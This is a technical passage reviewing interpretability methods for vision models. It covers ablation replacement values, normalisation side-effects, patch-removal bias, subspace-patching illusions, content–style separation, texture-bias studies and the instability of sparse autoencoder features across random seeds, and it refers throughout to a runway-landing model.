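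## Does ablation measure the feature or the disturbance?

Removing a component may give later layers activations unlike any they received in training. If the model fails because those activations are unusual, researchers will overestimate the component's contribution.

Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026), in *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, found a clear case in the register tokens, the extra tokens that belong to no patch. They replaced the four registers after every layer of a small DINOv3 and measured how well simple readouts could classify images, match patches between images and segment objects:

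| Registers replaced with | Classification | Matching | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (intact model) | 62.0% | 78.9% | 78.5% |
| Zeros | 25.4% | 57.8% | 47.6% |
| Their averages | 62.1% | 78.8% | 78.6% |
| Random noise with the usual mean and spread | 62.0% | 78.7% | 78.6% |
| Registers from another image | 62.0% | 78.6% | 78.6% |

Registers from a different image worked as well as the right ones, so these readouts seem to need register-like input but not the information specific to the image. Zeroing alone would have made the registers look indispensable. The gentler replacements could still detect a real dependence. When Parodi and colleagues replaced the class token with its average, classification accuracy fell to 0.1%, which is chance for 1,000 classes.

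### Four replacement values

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) uses one notation for the usual ways of replacing a component's value. Let A(x) be the component's value on image x, and M(x, a) the model's output on x when a replaces that value. X′ is another image, drawn at random.

- Zero ablation: M(x, 0)
- Mean ablation: M(x, E[A(X′)])
- Resample ablation: M(x, A(X′))
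- Optimal ablation: M(x, a*), where a* = argmin_a E[L(M(X, a), M(X))]

L measures how far the ablated output is from the original, so a* is the constant that changes the output least on average. Li and Janson search for it by gradient descent.

Zero ablation shows what happens when the component is switched off. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of language models, points out that this removes both the component's average and its variation around that average, while mean ablation removes only the variation. Mean ablation therefore tests whether the model relies on how the component's activation varies between images. Resample ablation shows what happens when the component's activation comes from a different image, and optimal ablation shows how well the model could perform with no information from the component.

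Suppose a component has the value 4 on half of all images and 6 on the other half. The table gives the average squared error in the output for two ways in which later layers might use it:

| Replacement | Output = a | Output = (a − 5)² |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 26 | 576 |
| Mean (5) | 1 | 1 |
| Resample | 2 | 0 |
| Optimal | 1 | 0 |

In the first case, nearly all of the zero-ablation error occurs because 0 is far from any normal value. In the second, the output is 1 for every image, so the component's variation doesn't affect it. Mean ablation still causes an error because it sets the component to its average, 5, which no image produces.

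Li and Janson call the loss of information "deletion" and the harm from misleading or inconsistent information "spoofing". No replacement that ignores the image can do better than the best constant, a*, because the loss from a random replacement is an average of the losses from constants, none of which is lower than the loss from a*. Any loss beyond this optimal loss must therefore come from spoofing. They measured this in the language model GPT-2 small, on sentences where the model must predict which of two people receives something. For the median component, the optimal loss was 11% of the zero-ablation loss, 18% of the resample loss and 33% of the mean-ablation loss. If vision models behave similarly, much of the damage in published ablations comes from spoofing.

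Optimal ablation has its own weakness, because the best constant depends on the test images. If the runway were in the middle of nearly all the landing model's crops, replacing the output of a component that locates the runway with a constant meaning "middle" would make the component look unimportant. The softmax at the model's last step cancels any such constant, but the choice matters for edits in earlier layers.

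The choice of replacement can also change which components look important. *Conditional Co-Ablation* ranked attention heads by the damage from removing each one. This ranking identified the backup heads with an AUROC of 0.60 when the replacement was zero and 0.75 when it was the mean.

### Normalisation can strengthen what remains

A disturbance can also hide a component's importance. Transformers repeatedly rescale their tokens to a standard size, so removing one feature changes the scale of all the others. For example, a token with two features, (3, 4), has length 5, so a layer that scales it to unit length outputs (0.6, 0.8). Setting the first feature to zero gives (0, 4), which has length 4 and is scaled to (0, 1.0). The second feature's output rises from 0.8 to 1.0, even though the ablation changed only the first feature.

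If a task head adds the two numbers, its output is 1.4 before the ablation and 1.0 after it. The first feature had supplied 0.6, but removing it costs only 0.4. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* gives the general formula:

change in output = (S/S′ − 1) × original output + (S/S′) × change in the component's own contribution

Here S is the scale before the ablation and S′ is the scale after it. In the example, S/S′ is 5/4, which gives 0.25 × 1.4 − 1.25 × 0.6 = −0.4.

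The same paper attributes possibly 30% of the apparent compensation for removed attention heads to this effect. For one head in a small language model, the researchers looked at the words it contributed to most. Zeroing the head reduced the scale in every case, compared with 99% for mean ablation and 91% for resampling. This effect can produce apparent compensation even if no later component responds, so an experiment meant to show such a response should hold the scale fixed.

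### Blanking out part of an image

Experimenters who edit the image instead of the model's activity face a similar problem, because the model can respond to the black square itself. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) removed 16 × 16 pixel squares from ImageNet photographs. They painted the squares black for ResNet-50, a convolutional network. For a small vision transformer, they deleted the corresponding patch tokens, which is possible because attention works on any number of tokens.

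With half the squares removed, the ResNet's predictions shifted towards a few classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Its predictions also changed quickly when the researchers removed the least relevant regions first. The transformer's predictions mostly stayed the same or changed to a related class.

This comparison changes both the network and the method of removal. To separate their effects, an additional experiment blacked out squares for the transformer too. The transformer was still much less biased than the ResNet, but deleting tokens worked better than blacking out squares, so both the architecture and the method matter.

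The bias can make an ablation test useless. Jain and colleagues ranked image regions by their importance to the ResNet in four ways: using the network itself, a copy trained with another random seed, the transformer, and random choice. Blacking out the top regions changed the ResNet's answers about equally fast for all four rankings. When they ran the same test on the transformer by deleting tokens, the transformer's own ranking clearly performed best. Training the ResNet on images with missing squares also made the test work, but the retrained ResNet is a different network from the one the experimenter set out to study.

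The same caution applies to painting over a runway edge. A grey rectangle has four sharp edges, which an edge atom might detect. Filling the area with texture from the surrounding ground would be safer. Painting a patch of the same size elsewhere in the image would show how much of the effect comes from the painting itself.

### Combinations that no image produces

Replacement values that are each normal can still form an abnormal combination. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove this with a simple example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the activity for one class fills a circle of radius 1 around the origin, and two images have activity (1, 0) and (0, 1). Taking the first coordinate from the first image and the second coordinate from the second image gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the origin and therefore outside the circle.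 Only box-shaped regions aligned with the coordinates avoid this problem. In tests on language models, Grant and colleagues found that SAE reconstructions and two common kinds of edit all moved activity away from its usual distribution.

Such a shift doesn't undermine a claim about the output if later layers don't respond to it. In the two-neuron model from the first section, the head gives the satellite palette no weight, so the output would stay the same however strong the palette was.

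The harmful edits are those that switch on something that is normally off. In one example from Grant and colleagues, a unit computes h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄ and fires only if the result is positive. It gives 0 for both possible states of class A, (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0). One state for class B is (0, 0, 1, 0). Adding the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), produces (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The unit now gives 0.5, and this alone changes the answer from B to A. No real example of class A activates the unit, but an experimenter would conclude that the edit had reproduced how the network recognises class A.

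Grant and colleagues reduced the shift by training edits to produce states close to the average of real states with the intended properties. In a small artificial task, the distance from the usual distribution fell from 0.032 to 0.007 with no loss of accuracy. They warn that a smaller shift does not rule out hidden pathways, and they have no general method for telling harmful shifts from harmless ones. Checking whether an edit activates units that are inactive on real images of the target class would at least detect cases like the one above.

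### The dispute over subspace edits

The danger is greater when researchers train a direction to have a large effect. A common experiment copies activity along a direction v from one input to another:

h_new = h + [(h′ − h)·v] v

If the answer changes to match the second input, it is tempting to conclude that v stores the relevant property. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, built a small network for which this reasoning seems to fail. It turns a number x into three neurons, (x, 0, x), and computes

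output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

The first neuron has no effect on the output, the second is zero for every input, and the third equals x. Now let v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which leaves out the third neuron. Copying the component along v from the activations for x = 5 into those for x = 1 turns (1, 0, 1) into (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The edit takes the difference between the inputs from the first neuron, which doesn't affect the output, and adds half of it to the second, which is normally inactive.

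Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2 small. They trained a direction in one MLP to make the model predict the wrong name in a sentence, and copying activity along that direction reduced the correct name's lead by 46.7%. Copying the MLP's entire activity increased the lead by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output weights map to zero, the reduction shrank to 13.5%. A direction in the model's running sum passed the same test, with its effect falling only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

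Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the test also rejects correct answers. In the three-neuron network, everyone agrees that (0, 0, 1) carries the number. But part of this direction, (0, −0.4, 0.8), has no effect on the output. Copying along the remaining part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so 20% of the effect remains. They also note that the MLP edit changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they consider a failure to find anything. They think that what Makelov et al. call an illusion is just a result of how networks spread information over neurons.

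The first objection shows that failing the test doesn't prove a direction false. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the three neurons would swap the roles of the "true" and "illusory" directions. But in GPT-2, a similar rotation would have to mix separate parts of the model. The second objection is weaker because several components can share a task, and one of them can reduce the lead a lot without reversing the answer.

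Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, suggest comparing the effect of copying along each trained direction with the effect of copying the whole state. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest changes the output in the opposite direction. In the MLP, copying along the learned direction reduced the lead while copying the whole state increased it, which is a strong warning sign. The comparison would not flag the toy case, though, because copying all three neurons changes the output by 4, the same as copying along v. The remaining directions contribute −4 and 4, which cancel.

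Across fourteen language models, Tanyel and Ayvaz also found that when training rewarded ever larger effects, trained directions in the last state before the output had much larger effects than the whole state. Training the directions to match the whole state's effect removed most of the excess. K-SVD fits the atoms without using the landing model's corners, so nothing in the fitting favours inactive pathways. A direction trained to move the corners would need these checks.

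### Disturbances of equal size

The most direct control is a meaningless disturbance of the same size. To test the blocks of MambaVision, Kousar and Zia calculated the change that mean ablation makes to each token, then applied that change with its entries shuffled. In the smallest version, removing one block lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average. The shuffled change lowered it by almost the same amount, differing by less than 0.02 points on average. The small losses from removing single blocks are therefore weak evidence of what those blocks compute, although removing a whole group does far more damage than the shuffled control.

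The same control did find content in DeiT-Small, an ordinary vision transformer, where real ablations lowered performance by up to 4.2 points more than shuffled ones. The DeiT results also revealed a flaw in the control. In the first layer, the shuffled change lowered performance by 10.1 points and the real one by 1.4, possibly because shuffling moved large values into entries that are normally small. For MambaVision, Kousar and Zia therefore also flipped the signs of random entries, which keeps each entry's size, and reached the same conclusion. A single shuffle is also not enough. In the largest MambaVision, three blocks appeared to carry content after one shuffle, but the effect shrank when averaged over ten.

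For a single atom, a random direction of equal length can be too weak a control. The landing model's tokens have 384 dimensions, so a random direction typically has only about 1/√384, or 5%, of the effect on a corner's logit that a perfectly aligned direction has. Almost any atom that overlaps with the head's weights will have a larger effect. Another atom, scaled to the same strength on the same patches, is a stricter control.

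Another control applies the same direction to a different part of the image. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026), which edits models that answer questions about images, adds the direction to background patches instead of the object. It also uses random directions, and even these changed which answer ranked higher on some images where the original margin was small. A few changed answers are therefore weak evidence unless we also know how many the control changed.

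### Reconstruction and edit strength

If an experiment edits features through an SAE, the reconstruction alone can change the output. Lee and Har (2026) measured this effect separately in *Steering Sparse Autoencoder Latents to Control Dynamic Head Pruning in Vision Transformers*, using a vision transformer with a small extra network that chooses which attention heads to run for each image. Replacing that network's input in the last layer with an unedited SAE reconstruction lowered accuracy by 0.12% and raised the share of heads in use by 0.025.

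Strengthening the features typical of "bowl" then reduced the share of heads in use on bowls from 0.72 to 0.33, far more than reconstruction alone did on average. Accuracy on bowls rose from 76% to 82%, but this is less convincing because the researchers show the five classes with the largest gains. A fair baseline would be the effect of reconstruction measured only on bowls.

Stevens and colleagues avoided the problem by adding the reconstruction error back. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, avoided it by subtracting only one feature's contribution from the original token. Li also prefers ablation to steering because ablation doesn't require choosing a strength.

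For other edits, a comparison is fair only if the edits are equally strong, and strength can be defined in several ways. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) sets the size of an edit relative to the length of all the patch tokens combined. By this measure, an edit of length 1 on each of 256 patches is the same size as an edit of length 16 on a single patch (√256 = 16), but the two could have very different effects on a predicted corner.

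Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, show that the conclusion can depend on how the edits' strengths are matched. They edited the same features in a language model to switch its answer between "is" and "are", using two methods of calculating the features' strengths. The standard method succeeded on 175 of 304 inputs. The second method, with its edits scaled to the same total length, failed on 11 of those 175 and succeeded on one other input. When the edits were instead scaled to shift the model's whole output distribution equally far, the two methods agreed on every input. This agreement is partly built in, because the scaling uses the same output that the test examines, and the researchers treat it only as a diagnostic. On a set of 24 inputs, matching the length at each word separately gave the closest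 agreement.

The landing dataset contains images of the same aircraft position from several sources, which allows a replacement that avoids many of these choices. With a dictionary for layer 6, an experimenter could replace a palette atom's strength on each patch of a satellite image with its strength on the same patch in X-Plane. Li and Janson call this counterfactual ablation and note that suitable pairs may be difficult or impossible to find for some tasks. The atom would keep a realistic value for that scene, although the rest of the token would still come from the satellite image. If mean ablation moved the corners and this swap did not, the disturbance would be the more likely cause.

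## Are content and style separate parts of the model?

Swapping a palette atom without changing the runway's layout makes sense only if the model stores palette and layout separately. Whether it does depends partly on how we define content and style, and researchers use several conflicting definitions.

### One patch of haze under four definitions

Valentin and colleagues sorted their runway atoms by how evenly each occurs across image sources. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) uses photographs redrawn in the style of paintings. Content is what two renderings of the same photograph share, and style is what two photographs share when redrawn after the same painting.

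Work on image classifiers more often contrasts shape with texture. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) defines texture as a pattern that repeats within patches of various sizes, as in a honeycomb. It defines shape as geometric structure that doesn't repeat, including distinctive parts as well as outlines.

Another definition comes from self-supervised training, where a model learns without labels by giving similar representations to two altered copies of a photograph. Alterations such as crops and colour changes are called augmentations. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) defines content as whatever the augmentations always leave unchanged, and style as whatever they may change.

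They also proved when such training isolates content. Let content variables c and style variables s produce an image x = f(c, s), and let an augmentation produce x̃ = f(c, s̃). The encoder g minimises

E‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² − H(g(x))

where H is entropy, which is highest when the outputs spread evenly over the available space. The first term penalises any trace of style, because style differs between the two copies. The entropy term stops g from giving every image the same output and rewards it for keeping all the content. At the minimum, g(x) holds all the content and no information from the style variables beyond what the content implies, provided that:

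- f is smooth and has a smooth inverse, so the image determines c and s;
- c and s vary continuously, and practically every combination can occur;
- every style variable has some chance of changing, and can move to any nearby value when it does;
- g has exactly as many outputs as there are content variables.

The theorem also assumes unlimited data and perfect training. It doesn't guarantee that content will lie in a linear subspace, since g may encode it in any invertible form. In simulations, an encoder with spare outputs stored some style in them, which raises the entropy.

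The choice of augmentation decides what ends up as content. Von Kügelgen and colleagues trained encoders on rendered objects from seven classes, then measured how well a predictor could recover each property from the result (1 is perfect):

| Augmentation | Object class | Object position | Background hue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| Large crops | 0.28 | 0.09 | 1.00 |
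| Both | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.01 |

The background's hue is content if training uses only crops, and style if it uses colour distortion. Training with crops alone made the encoder discard the object's position, which is the only thing the head of a landing model has to output.

Haze shows how far the definitions diverge:

| Definition | Haze is… |
|---|---|
| Even activity across image sources | style if only some sources contain it, content if all contain it equally |
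| Pairs of stylised images | style if it comes from a misty painting, content if it comes from the photograph and survives the redrawing |
| Shape against texture | neither, because it has no outline and no repeating pattern |
| Unchanged by augmentation | content if training uses only crops, style if it also varies contrast and brightness |

A result about "style" in one of these senses therefore may not apply to the runway atoms, which Valentin and colleagues sorted in another.

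### Sorting, rotating and stretching

Saha and colleagues looked for separate content and style components in 2026, using the stylised-image definition. They take the activity h in a model's second-to-last layer, averaged over the image, and multiply it by a matrix Q that divides it into three blocks:

Q·h = (content block, style block, remainder)

They train three kinds of Q, each more flexible than the one before. A permutation only reorders the neurons, so each neuron goes entirely into one block. An orthogonal map, essentially a rotation, mixes neurons but preserves lengths and angles. An invertible map can also stretch and shear the space. Its condition number, the ratio of its largest stretch to its smallest, measures how unevenly it stretches the space.

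Suppose one unit of content adds (1, 0) to two neurons and one unit of style adds (0.6, 0.8). Content 2 and style 1 then give (2.6, 0.8). Sorting the neurons fails, because the first responds to both properties. A rotation can produce one axis that ignores style, but the axis perpendicular to it will respond to both. An invertible map recovers both strengths:

style = 0.8 / 0.8 = 1

content = 2.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 2

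To train Q, the researchers redrew 800 photographs in the style of 800 paintings, which gave 640,000 images. The content block's loss for an image x is

−log [ exp(sim(x, x⁺)/τ) / Σ exp(sim(x, x⁻)/τ) ]

where sim is similarity within the block, x⁺ is the same photograph in another style, the x⁻ are other images, and τ controls how heavily close rivals count. The style block has the same loss, except that x⁺ is a different photograph in the same style.

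The test used 100 new photographs and 100 new paintings, so each of the 10,000 images had 99 others with its content and 99 with its style. For each image, the researchers found the 99 nearest neighbours within each block. Style selectivity is

(share of style-block neighbours with the same style) / (share of content-block neighbours with the same style)

and content selectivity is the reverse. A value of 1 means that the blocks do not differ. The table gives style selectivity first and content selectivity second:

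| Model | Permutation | Rotation | Invertible map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-Base (transformer) | 1.1 / 1.0 | 7.2 / 2.6 | 16.1 / 5.3 |
| ConvNeXt-Base (convolutional) | 0.9 / 1.7 | 7.4 / 3.4 | 15.3 / 10.1 |
| DINO ViT-Base (predecessor of DINOv2) | 1.7 / 1.4 | 5.1 / 2.3 | 14.0 / 7.7 |
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 1.3 / 1.0 | 1.2 / 1.1 | 1.2 / 1.2 |

In Swin-Base, the permutation did not usefully divide the neurons between content and style. A rotation did separate the two, although it adds no information and preserves distances in the full space. The separation must therefore lie along directions that combine many neurons, which is why Saha and colleagues place it in subspaces.

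Each kind of map includes the previous one as a special case, so the order of the three results is expected. The size of the jump from permutation to rotation is more informative, although part of it could come from a poor search for the best permutation. The "permutation" could blend neurons during training, and the researchers rounded it to a true permutation only at the end. The further rise from 7.2 to 16.1 suggests that content and style directions are not perpendicular, but stretching can also improve retrieval by giving the useful directions more weight.

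The style block in Swin-Base also contains a lot of content, more than a selectivity of 16.1 suggests. When only the single nearest neighbour was counted, neighbours in the style block showed the same scene 69% as often as neighbours in the content block. The content block contains little style that affects its neighbours, since they shared the same style only 14% as often as neighbours in the style block.

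The ResNets are the main exception. Saha and colleagues suggest that these models encode style in a form that is harder to separate linearly. But the style block in ResNet-50 found the same scene almost exactly as often as the content block. Training had removed hardly any content from it, which could also happen if the optimisation failed. The researchers say that their method is sensitive to settings such as learning rate and block size, so the ResNet result is weak evidence that no separation exists.

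### The double dissociation index

Retrieval shows what information a subspace contains. To show that two functions depend on different parts of a system, neuropsychologists look for a double dissociation: damage to one part impairs only one function, and damage to another part impairs only the other. Saha and colleagues turn this into a number, the double dissociation index (DDI):

DDI = max(0, smaller intended loss − larger unintended loss)

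They measured it in small recurrent networks, which update an internal state step by step. In one task, a network receives noisy evidence about motion and colour, along with a signal that indicates which to report. At every step, the researchers applied Q to the state, set one block to zero and mapped the result back with Q⁻¹. With an invertible map, accuracy was:

| Removed | Motion | Colour |
|---|---|---|
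| Nothing | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion block | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour block | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Remainder | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The intended losses are 36.4 and 31.4 points, and the unintended ones are 3.6 and 2.6. The index is therefore 0.314 − 0.036 = 0.28. Guessing gives 50%, so the index could hardly be much above 0.37 here. Permutations and rotations scored close to zero on the same task.

The experiment also showed that probes can find directions that accuracy barely depends on. Single directions predicted the strength of the motion and colour evidence well (R² of 0.77 and 0.76), but removing either one changed accuracy by less than half a point.

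Other networks learned eleven tasks at once, and Saha and colleagues tried to separate two of them, responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and choosing the stronger of two stimuli. In a network with softplus activation, many neurons specialised in one task, and groups of neurons gave an index of 0.59. A rotation raised it to 0.73, and an invertible map gave 0.70. In a tanh network, groups of neurons scored 0.00, and even a trained permutation reached only 0.08, while a rotation scored 0.37 and an invertible map 0.47. Someone who removed only neurons from the tanh network would have concluded that the two tasks share everything.

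### Does a flexible map create the separation?

Saha and colleagues report no double dissociation index for any vision model. They write in the abstract that content and style "dissociate under subspace ablation", but their vision results come from retrieval. In the discussion, they propose the missing experiment as a next step: removing the content subspace and checking whether object recognition gets worse while texture judgements do not.

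The difference matters because nearest neighbours can miss information that is still in the block. Suppose the style block has two coordinates, one equal to the style's strength and the other to 0.001 times the content's. Style almost entirely determines the neighbours, but a linear probe can multiply the second coordinate by 1,000 and read the content perfectly. Some of the trained maps had condition numbers of around 10,000, so they could shrink content this much without removing it. A content probe trained on the style block would detect what remains. The ablation would also take little compute for the classifiers, because little more than the classification head comes after the layer.

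An obvious worry is that a sufficiently flexible map could separate anything. The appendices contain several controls for this:

- With randomly shuffled content and style labels, selectivity in Swin-Base fell to about 1 for every kind of map.
- In the motion and colour networks, random maps with the same stretches as the trained ones had an average index of 0.0009, compared with 0.261 for the trained maps. Maps trained on shuffled targets reached 0.010.
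- In the eleven-task networks, pairs of tasks that share computations never scored above about 0.05.
- On digits drawn in 100 styles, the method separated content from style but failed to separate an image's exact content from its digit class. It should fail there, because the exact content determines the class.

Content and style also stayed separate in Swin-Base when the block sizes changed, as long as neither block took up more than about 40% of the dimensions.

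These controls make it very unlikely that the map creates the structure itself, but the separation may have a simpler explanation. Every photograph appears in every style, so content and style vary independently in the training images. If a model has linearly independent sets of directions for them, an invertible map can always move those sets into separate blocks, whether or not the model uses them separately. The structure might even come from the images, since average colour is a linear function of the raw pixels. Applying the method to raw pixels and to an untrained network would show how much training adds to the separation.

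The other tests in the appendices gave mixed results. The content block was better than the style block at matching silhouettes to edge drawings of the same objects. On images that combine one category's shape with another's texture, the content block favoured shape and the style block favoured texture, but both found the right texture category easily. Saha and colleagues attribute this partly to the broad categories. The remainder also carries information. In the experiment that tried to separate content from digit class, it retrieved style better than either trained block, and removing it from the motion and colour networks harmed both tasks.

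### The dispute over texture bias

The images with conflicting shapes and textures come from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), in which Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues showed people and convolutional networks pictures such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. People mostly answered "cat", while the networks mostly answered "elephant". The researchers concluded that machine recognition relies too much on texture, and many later papers adopted their test.

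The test's score is the share of shape answers among all answers that match either the shape or the texture. Kim and colleagues object that this score hides how well a model recognises either one. A model that names the shape on 8% of images and the texture on 2% gets the same score as a model with 80% and 20%. With all their usual labels available, convolutional networks named the shape in only 4% of the images and the texture in 21%. People also often disagreed about which textures the images contained.

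In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) add that the borrowed textures carry colours and pieces of outline, and fill the background as well as the object. Participants in the original study also answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have steered them towards shape. More fundamentally, putting shape and texture in conflict shows which cue a model follows, but not how much it needs either one on an ordinary photograph.

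Burgert and colleagues therefore weakened one cue at a time. They cut images into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt global shape, used a 6 × 6 grid for local shape, smoothed fine detail to suppress texture, and removed colour. The table gives the share of its original accuracy that each observer kept:

| Observer | Global shape | Local shape | Texture | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
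| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| Vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |

By this measure, the older ResNet depends most on local shape. But shuffling 36 pieces creates false edges between them and may simply do more damage than smoothing does, which is the same problem as comparing ablations of different sizes.

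Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to match the damage. They describe each image by fixed, hand-designed measurements and calculate

J = (scatter between categories) / (scatter within categories)

damage = 1 − J(altered images) / J(original images)

They then compared blurring, which suppresses texture, with a smooth warp, which distorts shape. When both damaged the images equally, all five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from the blur, which again suggests that the networks rely more on texture.

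This does not settle the dispute. Jiang and colleagues both replaced the shuffling with a warp and matched the damage, so either change could have reversed the result. Their blur also removes shape. In their own checks, one measure of edge preservation fell to 57% of its original value. They fitted the damage scale, keeping up to 512 dimensions, to the same 800 images they used to calculate J for the originals, so the scale may partly measure any departure from those particular images.

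The answer may not be the same for all models. Burgert and colleagues found that networks trained on aerial and satellite images depended more on texture than networks trained on everyday photographs, while those trained on medical images depended more on colour. Classes such as fields and residential areas are largely defined by their texture, so dismissing texture as style could be a mistake when validating a model trained on aerial or satellite images.

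### Where style remains in vision models

Even a classifier that depends mainly on shape may retain style. The University of Toronto's *Probing vision transformers across abstraction and style* uses images of objects redrawn in 1,000 artistic styles. In the late layers of several frozen vision transformers, the class token's nearest neighbour had the same style less than 1% of the time. A trained linear map to 256 dimensions raised this to about 88%. The class token already contained the style information, but differences in content dominated the distances. With larger maps, a greater share of the remaining wrong matches showed the same kind of object as the original image. This resembles the content left in Swin-Base's style block.

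*Interpreting style–content parsing in vision–language models* reports a similar pattern across layers. The vision encoder strongly preserved style while becoming more selective for content. The language part of the model then strengthened content and weakened style.

DINOv2 also keeps some style information separate, on its register tokens. Fel and colleagues found hundreds of atoms exclusive to these tokens, but only one exclusive to the class token. Pictures of the register atoms suggested that they represent properties of the whole image, such as lighting, motion blur, lens effects and artistic style. The runway dictionary would miss such atoms because it covers only patch and class tokens.

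The evidence for what the register atoms mean comes from looking at pictures. A simple test would be to add motion blur to a sharp photograph and check whether the supposed blur atom activates. It is also unclear whether anything depends on these atoms. In Parodi and colleagues' DINOv3 experiment, registers from another image worked just as well. If DINOv2 behaves the same way, its register atoms could describe style accurately without affecting tasks such as classification or segmentation.

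### Editing a watercolour feature

In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) edited a style in FLUX.1, an image generator that turns noise into a picture in several steps. FLUX.1 processes the prompt and the image in two streams that exchange information through attention. The researchers replaced its MLPs with transcoders, networks that predict an MLP's output from its input as a sum of a few features. This let them calculate how much each earlier feature contributes to a later one.

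They traced a feature for watercolour style in layer 11 and found five stylistic components, but no contributing features related to the object in the picture. Three are in the image stream, including one for clouds and steam and one for bright, multicoloured images. The other two are in the text stream and respond to descriptions of pastel colours and to phrases such as "light haze".

For the prompt "a cat, watercolor painting", multiplying the activity of all five components by 15 produced looser washes and spilled colour, while multiplying it by −15 made the picture more realistic. The cat remained in both cases. Suppressing the text features for watercolour during the first two of four steps removed the style, but suppressing them during the last two did not visibly change the picture.

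This is more direct evidence than retrieval, because the edit changed the style and left the subject in place. But Mazur and colleagues present it as an illustration. They ran blind evaluations of ten other interventions but not this one, because style has no simple criterion of success. A generator may also organise style differently from a model that detects runways.

The haze component raises further doubt about whether style is separate, because it also responds to the word "smoke", which in many prompts names something that should appear in the scene. Suppressing the five components for the prompt "smoke over a harbour, watercolor painting" would be a harder test than the cat prompt. If the smoke disappeared along with the washes, the model would be using one feature for both content and style.

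## Would another dictionary find the same features?

In FLUX.1, one transcoder component responds to both "light haze" and "smoke". Checking whether a second transcoder, trained from a different random start, also combines them would help show whether the generator itself represents the two as one thing. The same doubt applies to any learned dictionary. If a second training run produces different atoms, a convincing picture and a large ablation effect may describe the dictionary and not the model.

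Suppose a patch in a two-neuron model has activity (1, 2), and the task head simply returns the first neuron. One dictionary has an atom for runway edges, (1, 0), and an atom for threshold markings, (0, 1). Another has the atoms (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8). Both rebuild the patch exactly:

(1, 2) = 1·(1, 0) + 2·(0, 1)

(1, 2) = 2·(0.8, 0.6) + 1·(−0.6, 0.8)

With the first dictionary, removing the edge atom lowers the output from 1 to 0, and removing the marking atom has no effect. With the second, removing one atom lowers the output to −0.6 and removing the other raises it to 1.6. All four results are correct, but they suggest different accounts of what the head uses. The first dictionary is sparser only if many patches contain an edge or a marking but not both, since those patches need one atom in the first dictionary and two in the second.

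### Same data, different random start

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both had about 32,000 atoms and were trained on the same data in the same order, so only their random starting weights differed. The researchers paired the atoms one-to-one across the two SAEs to maximise the average similarity between paired atoms. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two atoms' directions, which is 1 if the directions are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular.

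An SAE stores two directions for each atom. The encoder direction determines how strongly the atom responds to a token, and the decoder direction is what the atom adds to the rebuilt token. An atom counted as shared if both directions matched the same atom in the other SAE with a cosine of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the atoms met this standard, even though it allows an angle of about 45 degrees. In an SAE with 131,000 atoms, trained on the larger model Llama 3 8B, 30% did. Training more SAEs only slowly increased the share of atoms with a counterpart. With nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the atoms in any one of them still had no counterpart in the other eight.

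Smaller dictionaries and longer training gave more overlap. An older SAE design that penalises total activity also gave more overlap than the TopK design, which keeps a fixed number of atoms per token.

Automatic explanations fitted the unshared atoms less well on average, but some of these atoms were still interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1, although its cosine similarity to its partner in the other SAE was only 0.10. A clear label is therefore weak evidence that another run would produce the same atom.

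### Tying atoms to real activations

Vision models have the same problem. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, measured it with the average cosine between paired atoms:

stability = max_π (1/n) Σ_i d_i·d′_π(i)

Here n is the number of atoms, and π(i) is the partner of atom i in the second dictionary. For TopK SAEs trained on DINOv2, the stability was 0.54. The researchers take this to mean that roughly half the concepts survive a new run, but the same average could also result from every atom changing somewhat. In one example, the second most important concept for "rabbit" had no close counterpart in another run (a cosine of 0.58). A ranking of atoms by their importance to a task head can therefore change with the random seed.

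Their remedy is to build each atom from real activations. They group the training activations into 32,000 clusters and take the centre of each, which gives a matrix C. Every atom must then be a weighted average of these centres, apart from a small correction Λ:

D = W·C + Λ

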